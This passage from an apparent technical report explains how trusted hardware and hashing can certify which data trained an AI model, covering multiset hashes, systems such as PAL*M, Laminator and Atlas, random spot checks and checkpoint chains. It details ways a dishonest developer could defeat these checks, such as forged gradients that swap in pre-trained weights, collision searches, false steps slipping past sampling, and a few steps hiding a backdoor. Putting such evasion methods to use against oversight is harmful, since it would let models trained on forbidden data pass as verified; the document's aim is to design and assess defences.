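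The 2003 paper also offers three constructions that take less computation. The first combines hashes with exclusive-or, a bitwise operation in which two copies of the same value cancel out, so it needs a separate count of the items and still gives weaker protection against repeated items. The second adds the hashes together. Both need a secret key, which would be awkward for training data because a data supplier would need the key to publish a reference value, and a prover who obtained it might be able to construct collisions. The third adds lists of numbers instead of multiplying. It needs no key and runs faster than the product, but its hashes are much longer.

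### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has three records, A, B and C, and the prime is 101. Each record is joined with its index and hashed, which gives 7, 12 and 5. The product of these hashes is 420. Dividing it by 101 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the reference value.

If the loader reads the records in the order C, A, B, the running value starts at 1 and goes to 5, then 35, then 420 mod 101, which is again 16. The other four orders also end at 16.

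If the prover replaces A with a record whose hash is 9, the product becomes 540 and the remainder 35, so the verifier sees a mismatch. If the loader reads A twice and never reads B, the product is 245 and the remainder 43. Two full passes over the original corpus give 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 54. A verifier who expects two passes can compute this by squaring the reference value, without seeing any of the records.

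With such a small prime, the prover could easily cheat. After replacing A, the prover could bring the result back to 16 by replacing B with a record that hashes to 43, since 9 × 43 × 5 = 1,935 leaves a remainder of 16. To find such a record, the prover could write harmless variations of a sentence until one hashed to 43, which would take about a hundred attempts on average. With a 2,048-bit prime, the same search would never finish, and the proof about discrete logarithms covers cleverer methods that alter many records at once.

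### What the product leaves out

The multiset hash does not record the order of the batches or which records shared a batch, and these can affect the finished model. *PAL*M* cites evidence that order can influence a model's fairness, and the memorization that Choi and colleagues test for is strongest for the latest records. A prover who wanted certain records to have more influence might therefore place them at the end, and the hash would be the same as for any other order.

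The host cannot impose such an order by itself, because the loader inside the CVM decides which record to request next, but the loader's settings could produce one. A verifier can fix the order indirectly by requiring a program that shuffles the data with a seed and includes the seed in the signed record. But a prover who picks the seed could try many and keep one that gives a convenient order, so it would be safer for the verifier to supply the seed, or for the program to derive it from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose.

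The researchers also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, which searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. One rule in the model treats two runs with the same multiset as having read the same sequence. This is true in the model, where the loader requests records 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not for two runs with different shuffles. The proof by hand allows records to arrive in any order and establishes only that each index received the right record.

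A hash chain is necessary if the verifier might later want to re-run part of the training, as in proof-of-learning. To reproduce an update, the verifier needs exactly the records that went into that batch, and the chain prevents the prover from inventing a different sequence afterwards. The chain is also needed to check claims about timing, such as a claim that a developer used some dataset only in the last stage of training. The loader can compute both a hash chain and a multiset hash. The verifier can then compare the multiset hash with a reference value immediately, while the chain commits the prover to an order that the prover can disclose later if asked.

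The product is also hard to check when the loader makes an incomplete pass over the data. *PAL*M* requires the loader to read every record exactly once, and recommends a Merkle tree for anything else. Developers often repeat good sources several times and use only part of a weaker one, and some data loaders drop the last batch if it is not full. A verifier can easily account for whole repetitions by raising a source's reference value to the power of the number of repetitions. But if the loader skips even one record, the product does not match any value a supplier has published, and it does not reveal which record is missing.

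### What the hashing costs

The researchers measured this overhead on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The table gives the average time per record and the measurements' share of the total running time. They compared each run with the same operation in a CVM without the measurements, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

| Operation | Computing per record | Multiset hashing per record | Share of total time, corpus on disk | Share of total time, corpus in memory |
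|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | 3.75 ms | 2.54 ms | 42.50% | 0.021% |
| Preprocessing (1/100 of the corpus) | 4.09 ms | 2.57 ms | 37.64% | 0.44% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 43.07 ms | 2.44 ms | 5.61% | 0.014% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (on a different dataset) | 311.1 ms | 2.36 ms | 1.40% | 0.19% |

Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it afterwards. This adds relatively little time when the GPU spends 43 milliseconds training on the record, but a lot when the program only counts words. Hashing from disk increased the running time by 5.9% for training GPT-2 (from 401 to 425 minutes), 60% for preprocessing and 74% for the statistics.

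Arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers takes up almost all of the hashing time. Hashing for the same training run took 2.27 seconds with the corpus in memory and 23.86 minutes with the corpus on disk, about 630 times as long. The paper attributes the difference to a modular exponentiation and a multiplication for every record. The 2003 definition requires only one hash and one multiplication to add an item, and optimized software can multiply numbers of this size in microseconds. The prototype's measuring code is in Python, so a more careful implementation would probably be much faster.

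Hashing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 9,900 core-hours, assuming 14.6 billion records of 1,024 tokens and 2.44 milliseconds per record. A thousand processor cores could finish in ten hours, and in practice the work would be spread over the whole training run. Larger models need more computation per record, so hashing should take up a smaller share of the total as models grow. Longer records would also reduce the hashing time, because the measured time per record hardly depends on length. The short passages in the statistics test took slightly longer to hash than sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 8,192 tokens per record, the total would drop to roughly 1,200 core-hours. A hash chain would need only about 16 core-hours for the same corpus if it ran at the speed of the in-memory test.

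Other multiset hashes could also save time. When the researchers tried a version that uses points on an elliptic curve instead of a large prime, the hashing time for dataset statistics fell by 47%. This version's running time varies with the data and could reveal something about it, so they recommend a different method of mapping records to the curve when the data is private.

Lewi, Kim and colleagues (2019) developed another alternative, LtHash, in *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing*, and Facebook has used it in production. LtHash turns each item into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The paper's settings give at least 200 bits of security, so finding a collision should take at least about 2²⁰⁰ steps.

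*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) runs a version of LtHash on the GPU. It hashes each sample after the sample arrives in the GPU's memory and adds the hash to a running total for that sample's supplier. At the end, it checks each total against the supplier's signature. It can therefore handle a shuffled batch with data from many suppliers, and going from one supplier to 128 increased the checking time by only 15%. With 32 samples per batch, the checks took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data on an image dataset and 5% on a text dataset. A conventional version on the CPU took 41% and 76%.

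Those percentages exclude the training itself, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table. The hash was only 64 bytes long, a quarter of the length of a 2,048-bit product, although Clarke and colleagues found that hashes based on adding lists need to be considerably longer. A version strong enough to resist a determined prover might be slower. Gan and Ghodsi considered a different adversary, one who tampers with data before it reaches an honest user, and they assume the user's own machine is secure.

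Their approach has one advantage for an attested data loader. If the GPU hashes the data after receiving it, the hash also covers the transfer from the CPU, including the part of NVIDIA's closed software that Gu and colleagues could not examine. The hashing program would have to run in GPU confidential mode, under the control of a measured CVM. Gan and Ghodsi call that technology complementary to their own, but they tested on a workstation GPU without it.

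### From the original corpus to the tokenized records

Models train on tokens, so the loader often reads a file of numbers that an earlier program produced from the text. For the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers tokenized BookCorpus and joined the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. A hash of those sequences has no recognizable connection to a hash of the original books. If a supplier has published a hash of the books, the verifier needs evidence that the sequences came from those books.

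PAL*M* also attests the preprocessing. A program in a CVM reads the original dataset, converts it, and hashes both the input and the output. The hardware signs the two hashes together with the measurement of the software. When the training run later reports a hash of the data it read, the verifier checks that it matches the output hash from preprocessing. The training attestation also includes a hash of the tokenizer, because the same token IDs would represent different text under a different tokenizer.

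The supplier has probably published an ordinary hash of a file, but a program that reads records from disk produces a multiset hash, and neither can be calculated from the other. Another attested program therefore reads the dataset, computes both hashes and has the hardware sign them as a pair, which the paper calls measurement binding. The program has to compute both hashes from the same copy of each record. Otherwise, the host could supply different data for each hash. The same method can connect a multiset hash to the root of a Merkle tree.

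With all three attestations, the verifier can trace the data from the supplier's hash to the multiset hash of the original text, then to that of the tokenized sequences, and finally to the training run. On one hundredth of BookCorpus, measurement binding took 337.5 seconds, or 3.65 milliseconds per record, and preprocessing took 379 seconds instead of 236. At the same rate, binding the full corpus would take a little over nine hours. Both steps are slow for such simple operations, but a developer runs them once per dataset and can reuse the results for every model trained on it.

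The verifier also has to know what the preprocessing program does. Such programs commonly remove duplicates, filter out unwanted text and mix several sources. A program that inserted extra documents would still report correct hashes of its input and output. The verifier therefore needs a trusted reference value for the program, as it does for the loader. If the program uses any other data, such as a list of blocked websites, the attestation has to cover that too.

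*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies the same principle to a model's whole history. It requires an authenticated record of every transformation, from data processing to deployment, and a verifier should be able to detect steps that are missing or out of order. According to *PAL*M*, however, Atlas hashes whole files. If a training program then samples records from one of those files on an untrusted disk, the prover can still change the data between the check and the read.

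## How the data record is tied to the trained weights

A data loader passes each batch to the training step, which is separate code and usually runs on a separate chip. The loader's signed record shows that it read the batch, but not that the training step used it. The record would still be genuine if the training script discarded a batch of encyclopedia articles and trained on a different file, or if it trained on the recorded data for a month and then saved a different set of weights under the expected file name.

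Even one unprotected part of the training step can be enough. Suppose the loader, the weights and the code that applies each update are all inside a TEE, but the prover controls the GPU that calculates the gradient g. In plain gradient descent, each update subtracts η gₜ from the weights, where η is the step size. The prover has already trained another model, with weights W*, on forbidden data. For a single step, the GPU returns

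gₜ = (Wₜ₋₁ − W*) / η

The new weights are then exactly W*. The TEE signs correct hashes of the data and the weights, even though the data had almost no effect on the weights.

A sound proof has to cover everything between the hash of the batch and the hash of the finished model: the gradient calculation, the optimizer that turns gradients into updates, the weights held in memory between updates, and the code that writes the checkpoint. The systems researchers have built differ mainly in how much of this they protect.

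### AICert: a measured machine

AICert, the fine-tuning project that Aguirre and Millet presented in 2024, relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a software version of one. Its registers work like Intel's runtime registers. In AICert, the TPM's registers record the software that the machine loaded, the inputs to the fine-tuning job and the resulting weights. The TPM then signs the registers, which binds the software, inputs and weights together.

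A TPM measures software but does not isolate it or encrypt the machine's memory, so whoever controls the host could change the weights or data in memory after the measurements are complete. On a rented machine, the cloud company controls the host and usually supplies the TPM as software. AICert can therefore constrain a developer who rents from a cloud company that the verifier trusts, as long as the measured system gives the developer no way to log in and interfere. It would offer little protection against a developer with its own data center. The TPM's measurements also do not show what happened inside a GPU.

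### Laminator: all training on the CPU

In *Laminator*, a single Intel SGX enclave reads the data, trains the model and hashes the result without releasing any intermediate step to the host. The proof of training is a signature over hashes of the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished model.

SGX enclaves normally need specially written software. Laminator uses Gramine, a small operating system that runs inside an enclave and supports ordinary Python programs. Before the enclave starts, Gramine lists the hashes of all the program files, including the training library PyTorch, and the enclave's measurement covers this list. Gramine checks each file against the list when it reads it from disk. After training, the program puts a hash of its results in the field that SGX reserves for a program's own data, and requests a quote.

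The verifier keeps a table of reference values for approved enclaves and the claims each one may certify. For instance, an enclave approved for measuring a model's accuracy cannot certify which data trained the model.

The researchers trained six models, ranging from about 12,000 to 14.7 million weights, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time. For an image model with 9.2 million weights, they added 1.18 seconds to a run of more than five hours. These figures compare Laminator with the same training inside SGX, so they do not measure how slow it is to train on a CPU. A model with only 2 million weights took 59 hours to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews.

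Laminator keeps the whole training step inside the boundary, which makes its proof the easiest to interpret, but it is limited in the size of model it can handle. The researchers said they planned to support NVIDIA's H100, and three of them later worked on PAL*M, which supports it.

### Atlas and AIBoMGen: signed steps in a pipeline

Atlas covers more of a model's history but covers each step in less detail. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for a supply chain in which one company prepares the data, another rents out the computers and a third distributes the model. At each stage, a program called an attestation client hashes everything that enters and leaves. During training, it also records changes to the weights and settings. When a stage ends, the client signs the whole record with a key generated in the TEE.

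Each signed record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. The record for a fine-tuned model contains the hash of the record for the original model, which contains the hash of the record for the dataset. A verifier can follow these links back as far as its policy requires. It checks the signatures and the files' hashes, then the evidence about the machine and the operations it ran, and finally the order of the steps.

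The clients send their records to a public log based on an append-only Merkle tree, in which nobody can change or delete an old entry without changing the root. For an attested data loader, such a log would make it harder for a prover to show a regulator and a customer different histories.

The prototype runs on Intel TDX and stores its records in a format that media organizations use to trace the origin of photographs. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. They report that it slowed training by less than 8%, mostly because producing the records took time, but they describe this analysis as preliminary and give no detailed measurements.

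The GPU is the main gap. Spoczynski and colleagues list attesting GPUs and other accelerators as a remaining challenge, and *PAL*M* describes Atlas as excluding GPU execution from the trusted part of the system. If a GPU did the arithmetic, an Atlas record would show that a measured program received a certain dataset and later wrote certain weights, but it would not reveal the false gradient described above.

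AIBoMGen, another prototype, also issues signed records of training, but the observer is the training platform itself. The platform runs the developer's job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials, which lists what went into the model. A verifier can trust the signature only as much as they trust whoever runs the platform. A regulator could run such a platform for small developers. This would not help with a developer that trains on its own platform, because that developer would be signing its own claims.

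### VerifiableFL: evidence for every transformation

In federated learning, several parties each train on their own data and send a coordinator only their changes to the weights, which the coordinator combines. A party that lies about its data or training can spoil the result for everyone, and the others cannot inspect its data to find out.

VerifiableFL runs each step in what its designers call an exclave. According to *PAL*M*, an exclave is an enclave that provides only integrity and produces authenticated evidence of a computation's inputs and outputs. The prototype uses confidential virtual machine technology such as AMD SEV-SNP. A verifier can trace the final model back through every transformation to the participants' datasets by matching the hash of each step's output to the hash of the next step's input.

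The emphasis on integrity suits an attested data loader, because the attestation key is the only secret the hardware must keep from the prover. *PAL*M* notes that VerifiableFL does not address datasets too large for the virtual machine's memory.

### PAL*M: the virtual machine and the GPU together

PAL*M includes the GPU in the proof. *PAL*M* defines the property that a proof of training should establish as

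W = Train(D, A, T, K)

where W is the finished model, D the training data, A the model's architecture, T the training settings and K the tokenizer. The evidence consists of

h(W), h(A), h(T), h(K), h_D(D), G

where h is an ordinary hash, h_D is either an ordinary hash or a multiset hash, depending on whether the data fits in memory, and G is the GPU's signed attestation. The verifier can check this list without receiving the model or the data.

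The person who requests the proof, called the initiator, need not be the verifier. The protocol works as follows:

1. The initiator sends the prover the name of the operation, a challenge value and the inputs, or says where to find them. The prover's host saves them to disk.
2. The program in the trust domain reads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them as it uses them, and runs the training on the attested GPU.
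3. It hashes the finished model and the other outputs.
4. It puts the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into the REPORTDATA field of a TDX report, which has room only for a hash of this list.
5. Intel's quoting enclave checks the report and signs it, and the initiator passes the resulting quote to any verifier who wants it.

The verifier may not appear until a year after the training run, so it cannot supply a fresh nonce. The researchers therefore recommend deriving the run's challenge from a timestamp. A prover that also controls the initiator could choose a false timestamp. A random number that a public body publishes each day would be safer, because a prover could not have included it in an attestation before it was published.

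The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Hashing and signing added at most 2.27% to the running time. Producing the two hardware signatures took about a second, regardless of job size. The researchers used a single GPU and assumed the model's weights fit in its memory, which rules out the largest models.

### What the formal proof establishes

In the description of PAL*M's protocol that the researchers gave to Tamarin, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor, and can read, replace or replay any message that passes through them. The researchers asked Tamarin to prove six things:

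- The protocol never reveals the secret keys.
- The verifier accepts a quote only if the prover really launched the software image named in it.
- Every accepted quote comes from the genuine quoting enclave.
- The quoting enclave signs a report only after checking that nobody has altered it.
- The output named in the quote is the result of the named operation on the named inputs.
- Those inputs were loaded into protected memory.

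Except for one step, Tamarin proved these goals in a total of under three minutes, covering data in memory and on disk and both public and secret outputs. The researchers proved the remaining step, on multiset hashes, by hand.

The Tamarin proof rules out mistakes such as a quote that a prover could reuse for a different model. The proof models training as a single abstract function that turns an operation and its inputs into an output. It shows that nobody can replace the output on its way to the verifier, but not that the Python code implements the function correctly or that the GPU computes it correctly.

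The description also treats the GPU and the trust domain as one trusted unit, assuming that they exchanged keys before the trust domain started. It does not include the case in which the operator assigns a different GPU partway through. The proof therefore does not cover the unexplained registers and unencrypted bookkeeping that Gu and colleagues found on the link between the GPU and the trust domain. It also does not cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use, which the researchers exclude from their threat model.

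### Checking a sample of an unprotected GPU's work

Many GPUs in use, including NVIDIA's A100, have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes to leave such a GPU outside the boundary and have a TEE on the CPU repeat a random sample of its work. TrustFL, GINN and AFTUNE, which came earlier, also use a TEE for spot checks. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* calculates how much cheating can go undetected.

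It concerns differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. At each step, the program shortens every record's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the results and adds random noise:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η (ḡₜ + noise), where ḡₜ is the average of gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for record i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might promise to add it and then leave it out. The protocol uses the TEE to certify that the company added the noise, but most of the protocol would also help establish which data produced the weights.

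The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. It also chooses the seed that determines which records belong to each batch. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The GPU calculates the shortened and averaged gradient for the batch and sends it to the TEE, after which it cannot change its answer.
2. The TEE rejects the gradient if it is longer than C, which an honest average can never be.
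3. With probability p, the TEE selects the step for checking. It makes this random choice only after the gradient has arrived, so the prover cannot behave well on checked steps alone.
4. For a selected step, the TEE recalculates the gradient from the same batch and the same weights, and compares the two.
5. The TEE releases the seed for the noise, and both sides apply the same update to their copies of the weights.

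Recalculation on a CPU is slow, so the TEE queues the checks while training continues. It issues a certificate only after every queued check has passed.

The published steps fix the position of each record in the dataset but do not include a hash of the records. To support an attested data loader, the TEE would have to verify the records in each checked batch against a Merkle root that the prover committed to before training. A prover who substituted other records would then be caught as often as one who falsified the gradient.

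#### The chance of missing every false step

Suppose a fraction f of all steps is false and the verifier checks k steps at random. Each check lands on an honest step with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them do is about

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks miss all of them about 5% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks miss them all 74% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reduce that to 5%. The length of the run hardly matters as long as it has many more steps than the verifier checks.

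*Towards TEE-Certified DP* checks each step with a fixed probability instead, so its formula counts the false steps. With M of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With p = 10% and 50 false steps, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5%, which leaves a 0.5% chance of missing them all. The general formula gives nearly the same result. In a run of 10,000 steps, p = 10% means about 1,000 checks, and 50 false steps are 0.5% of the total, so the general formula gives a 0.7% chance of missing them all.

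No practical rate of checking reliably catches a single false step. With p = 10%, a false step escapes nine times out of ten, and in plain gradient descent one false gradient is enough to replace the whole model. The limit on gradient length is therefore essential. A gradient no longer than C can move the weights by at most ηC before the noise is added, so a prover who wants to move them a long way has to cheat many times. Ordinary training has no such guarantee unless the TEE imposes a limit. Developers of large language models often limit the length of the whole batch's gradient to keep training stable, and a TEE could enforce the same rule.

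#### Rounding differences

As in proof-of-learning, differences between chips force the verifier to accept small mismatches, and any tolerance gives a dishonest prover room for small changes.

The TEE keeps a running total of the small differences it finds on checked steps and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If one difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision and accepts the step only if the new difference is small enough. It also limits how many times this may happen.

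Because the checks are random, these limits also restrict what a prover can hide on unchecked steps. For GPT-2, there is at most a 5% chance that the hidden changes add up to more than 9.5 times C without the TEE stopping the run. A total of 9.5 times C is roughly the effect of nine or ten completely false steps. For RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, the corresponding threshold is 5.48 times C.

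#### What a few false steps can achieve

The researchers simulated a company that secretly trains a second model without the noise and uses false gradients to move the official model toward it. They let the company use the false gradients at the most favorable points in the run. With 50 false steps, the official model improved by less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth, so the researchers treat fewer than 50 false steps as tolerable.

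With 120 false steps on an image task, the attack gained almost nothing when the privacy protection was strong, but accuracy rose from 72% to 85% when it was weak.

These attackers only wanted a more accurate model. A prover who wanted to teach a model a forbidden skill or hide a backdoor in it might need fewer steps, which the experiments did not test. The paper describes its threshold as empirical, and its theorem shows that a few malicious steps could, in the worst case, weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. A regulator concerned about dangerous data should therefore not assume that 50 false steps are harmless.

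A dishonest prover could also keep trying until a false run is certified. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, this would take about 200 attempts on average, and most failed attempts would end early because the run stops at the first false step that is checked. The paper suggests that the TEE store a permanent record of the failure and refuse to certify anything afterwards. That record applies to only one TEE, so a prover with many machines could switch to another. Requiring provers to register every run in a public log before it starts would expose the repeated failures.

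#### Measured cost

The TEE was an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 processor cores, connected to one workstation GPU. The table shows how much longer training took than the same private training without checks. The last column estimates the time to run everything inside the CPU's TEE, based on a handful of steps.

| Model | Extra time, 10% of steps checked | Extra time, 15% of steps checked | All training inside the CPU's TEE |
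|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.6–6.9% | 11.8–17.7% | 9.2 times as long |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.4–4.6% | 11.7–14.2% | 8.3–8.4 times as long |
| RoBERTa base | 14.5–14.9% | 24.1–26.3% | 8.0–8.6 times as long |
| RoBERTa large | 10.8–13.5% | 26.2–30.2% | 8.5–9.0 times as long |

Training slows sharply when the share of steps checked rises from 10% to 15% because the GPU has to wait for the CPU. If the CPU takes about nine times as long as the GPU for each step, checking 10% of the steps takes 0.9 times as long as the training itself, so the CPU can just keep up. Checking 15% takes about 1.35 times as long. A faster GPU would need more CPU cores or a lower rate of checking. On an image task where the CPU was 20 times slower, checking 5% of the steps added 30.6% to the training time.

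The language models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the GPU had to send only a small gradient to the TEE. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would require sending about 32 gigabytes at every step, at four bytes per weight. The measured overhead is therefore weak evidence of what the overhead would be when training a large model from scratch.

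### Chaining the checkpoints of a long run

A single attestation cannot cover a training run of several months, because machines fail, engineers install software updates, and developers restart from an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong. The proof has to remain valid across these interruptions.

One solution is to divide the run into segments, each of which begins and ends with a checkpoint. The attestation for segment j would then be

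Aⱼ = Sign(program, h(Sⱼ₋₁), Rⱼ, h(Sⱼ))

where Sⱼ₋₁ is the starting checkpoint, Rⱼ the data record for the segment and Sⱼ the ending checkpoint. At the beginning of each segment, the measured program loads a checkpoint from disk into protected memory and hashes it there. The disk belongs to the prover, who may have altered the file, but then the hash will not match the end of the previous segment.

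The verifier checks every signature and confirms that each segment starts with the hash on which the previous one ended. The hash at the end of the final segment must match the hash of the model that the developer is selling or submitting for inspection. If the data records are multiset hashes, the verifier can multiply them to get the hash for the whole run. In the earlier example with three records and the prime 101, the hash would be 7 for a segment that covered A and 60 for a segment that covered B and C. Their product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101, the same as for a single uninterrupted pass.

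Existing systems already contain the necessary parts. *PAL*M* defines a separate proof for fine-tuning that includes the model's hash before and after the change, and a segment of a long run has the same form. Spoczynski and colleagues link the records by including the hash of each earlier record. None of these papers reports a test on a run that lasted months.

A checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to scale each update. A prover who could edit these averages between segments could influence later updates. The checkpoint should also contain the random-number generator's state and the loader's position in the shuffled data. Otherwise, the prover could choose where in the data to restart each segment.

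If the first segment begins with a checkpoint from the prover's disk, that checkpoint may already have been trained on undeclared data. The measured program must therefore create the initial weights itself, from a seed that appears in the attestation. PAL*M's definition of training from scratch does not list any starting weights, so a verifier has to check the program's code and settings to confirm that training starts from random weights.

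Hashing the checkpoints takes little time. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, PAL*M spent about 27 seconds on hashing, nearly all of it on the model's 15 gigabytes of weights. A checkpoint that also stores Adam's two running averages for each weight takes up 12 bytes per weight if all three values have four bytes each. For this model, that is 96 gigabytes, which would take about three minutes to hash at the same speed. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would take up 12 terabytes and need about six hours, or some 22 seconds if a thousand servers each hashed their own part. With a checkpoint every three hours, a 90-day run would produce 720 attestations.

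If a machine fails to produce an attestation for one segment, or a verifier later finds that the machine's software was out of date, the evidence for every later segment depends on a checkpoint of unknown origin. The developer would have to go back to the last good checkpoint and repeat the work from there. Shorter segments limit how much work has to be repeated.

A valid chain describes the path that led to the final model, but not the branches the developer abandoned. Developers have good reasons to abandon some branches, and a verifier who only wants to know which data trained the model can ignore the abandoned ones. Checking everything the developer attempted would require a log of all segments.

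### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same relation between data and weights without trusted hardware. The prover publishes hash-like commitments to the data and the weights. It then expresses the arithmetic of each training update as a system of equations and proves that it knows secret values that satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof, and physical control of the machine doesn't help the prover forge one.

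The obstacle is how much computation the prover needs. *Laminator* cites an experiment with logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, in which training and proving took 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records. For VGG11, an image model with roughly 10 million weights, *PAL*M* cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for a single update. The small GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues took 18,000 updates. Its model is over ten times larger than VGG11, but even if each update still took only 15 minutes to prove, the whole run would take more than six months.

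In September 2026, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reported that zero-knowledge proofs for private training still had an overhead of more than 1,000 times in some cases, for models with only 10 million weights. PAL*M's measurements slowed GPT-2 training by 5.9%. These figures come from different models and machines, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for the most advanced models, so the gap may narrow. Until it does, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof for a small and sensitive step, such as a calculation on the hashes of the data, and attested hardware for the training itself. Laminator's design allows a verifier to combine hardware attestations with other kinds of evidence, including zero-knowledge proofs.

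## What a valid record leaves unproven

Suppose the hardware keeps its attestation key secret, the loader hashes every record it reads, and an unbroken chain of certificates connects those records to the finished weights. The verifier then has reliable hashes of data it has never seen. The code that used the data may be hard to understand, and the prover chose which training runs to certify.

### A hash identifies data but does not describe it

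A reference value helps only with data that someone else has already examined, and much of a large developer's corpus is private. Checking hashes against a list of banned documents also works poorly, because it detects only exact copies and would miss any document the prover had reformatted.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that a cloud company could not check what type of data a customer trains on without direct access to the customer's code and data. A TEE can run such a check without exposing either. As with attested preprocessing, the hardware signs the hash of the corpus together with the program's output, here a test result such as the number of records about a forbidden subject. If the hash matches the data record from training, the result applies to the data that trained the model. *PAL*M* uses this method for its attested dataset statistics.

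The test must still be able to detect what it is meant to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, suggests several methods. A program can compare the frequency of tokens with the frequencies expected in ordinary text or code, or measure how well an existing model predicts the data. A capable AI model can check the records for suspicious features. The prover can also trace a random sample of records to a public dataset, a supplier or the program that generated them.

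All of these can fail. Regional languages and new kinds of synthetic data can make an honest corpus look strange. Someone can plant a hidden message in a public dataset before the prover collects it. A prover can also disguise the subject of the data; the paper's example is obfuscated biological sequences.

Computation is probably a smaller obstacle than false alarms. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, while reading takes about two. An inspecting model with one hundredth as many weights as the trained model could therefore read the whole corpus with about 0.3% of the computation needed to train on it once. But if it wrongly flagged one record in 10,000, the corpus of 14.6 billion records from the earlier examples would produce about 1.5 million false alarms. Having people read the flagged records for the verifier would give up the confidentiality that the TEE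 was supposed to protect.

A prover who knows the test can also prepare data that will pass it. After the prover confirms that the program outputs only a pass or a fail, the TEE could keep the test secret from them. Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also keeps some of its detection methods secret.

The verifier could also wait for better tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that securely stored records of past runs could deter violations, because a prover cannot know what future methods will find. The hash prevents the prover from substituting a cleaner corpus in the meantime, but the prover could still delete the original, so a rule would have to require storage and treat a missing corpus as a violation.

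### Information that reaches the model by another route

The loader hashes only what passes through it, which does not include the model's starting weights. A developer free to choose those several billion weights could start from an already trained model. The attestation can include the random seed used to generate the weights, and Shavit would require that seed to be short. A 32-byte seed, for example, is too small to contain a trained model.

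This rule doesn't work for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. The certificate includes that model's hash, but if another company trained the model without attestation, the verifier can't tell from the hash what data was used. The verifier then has to accept the existing model as an exception, test its behavior or forbid its use.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cluster can generate synthetic data internally, so a system that records only incoming files would miss it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes answers, a grading program scores them, and the scores determine the next update. The measured program would have to hash both the answers and the scores, and the certificate would have to identify the grading program.

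A model that writes training text for another model can pass on what it learned from its own data. One check in the working paper requires any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. The verifier could then follow the certificates from the new model to the model that wrote its training text, and then to that model's own training data. The trail might end at a dataset with a published hash, or at an older model with no certificate.

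Program files can also contain data. A configuration file of several gigabytes might hold model weights. The measurement of the confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents the prover from changing this file unnoticed, but the examiner has to ask why a training program needs it. The program must not accept data over a network connection unless the loader hashes that data.

### Code that does not do what it appears to do

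A measurement identifies code, as a hash identifies data, but it doesn't show what the code does, so whoever approves the code has to understand it. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but copies finished weights out of its supposed training data, and every hash in its record would be correct.

They propose a structural check that would rule this out. The prover's code must have the form

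Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + u(g₁, …, gₜ), where gₜ = ∇L(Wₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient for batch Bₜ, and u is the rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. The prover supplies the loss calculation, the gradient calculation and the update rule as separate functions. The verifier's program connects them and blocks any other communication between them.

The update rule receives gradients but never the data, so it cannot copy weights out of a batch. The paper suggests limiting the rule to fewer than 10,000 characters of code, too few to store a model. The verifier can check the gradients by substituting a gradient function it knows to be correct. Reviewers can then concentrate on the loss calculation, which has access to both the data and the weights.

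A dishonest loss function might still pull the model toward a hidden target. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the gradients are unusually similar to one another. The required form also excludes some honest code. For example, AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks each weight slightly at every step, so the formula would need another term to cover it.

Separating the functions may slow training, so the prover might submit one version for inspection and another that runs at full speed. The verifier would check that both give similar results. An attested data loader's hardware would certify the fast version, and the inspection would apply to that version only to the extent that the two agreed on the tested batches. The verifier could easily miss a few false steps, as with random checks of an unprotected GPU.

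This task is easier than the general search for hidden behavior in software because the verifier needs to know only what the code did with the inputs in this run, not what it would do with every possible input. The data record has already fixed the run's inputs.

The review is harder because a developer will usually want to keep its training methods secret, even though it can publish the loader's source code. An AI model could review the secret code inside a TEE, with the same risk of errors as when it inspects data. Formal verification, which proves mathematically how a program behaves, would give stronger assurance. Baker and colleagues call it an active but difficult field and warn that it could severely restrict how developers write their code.

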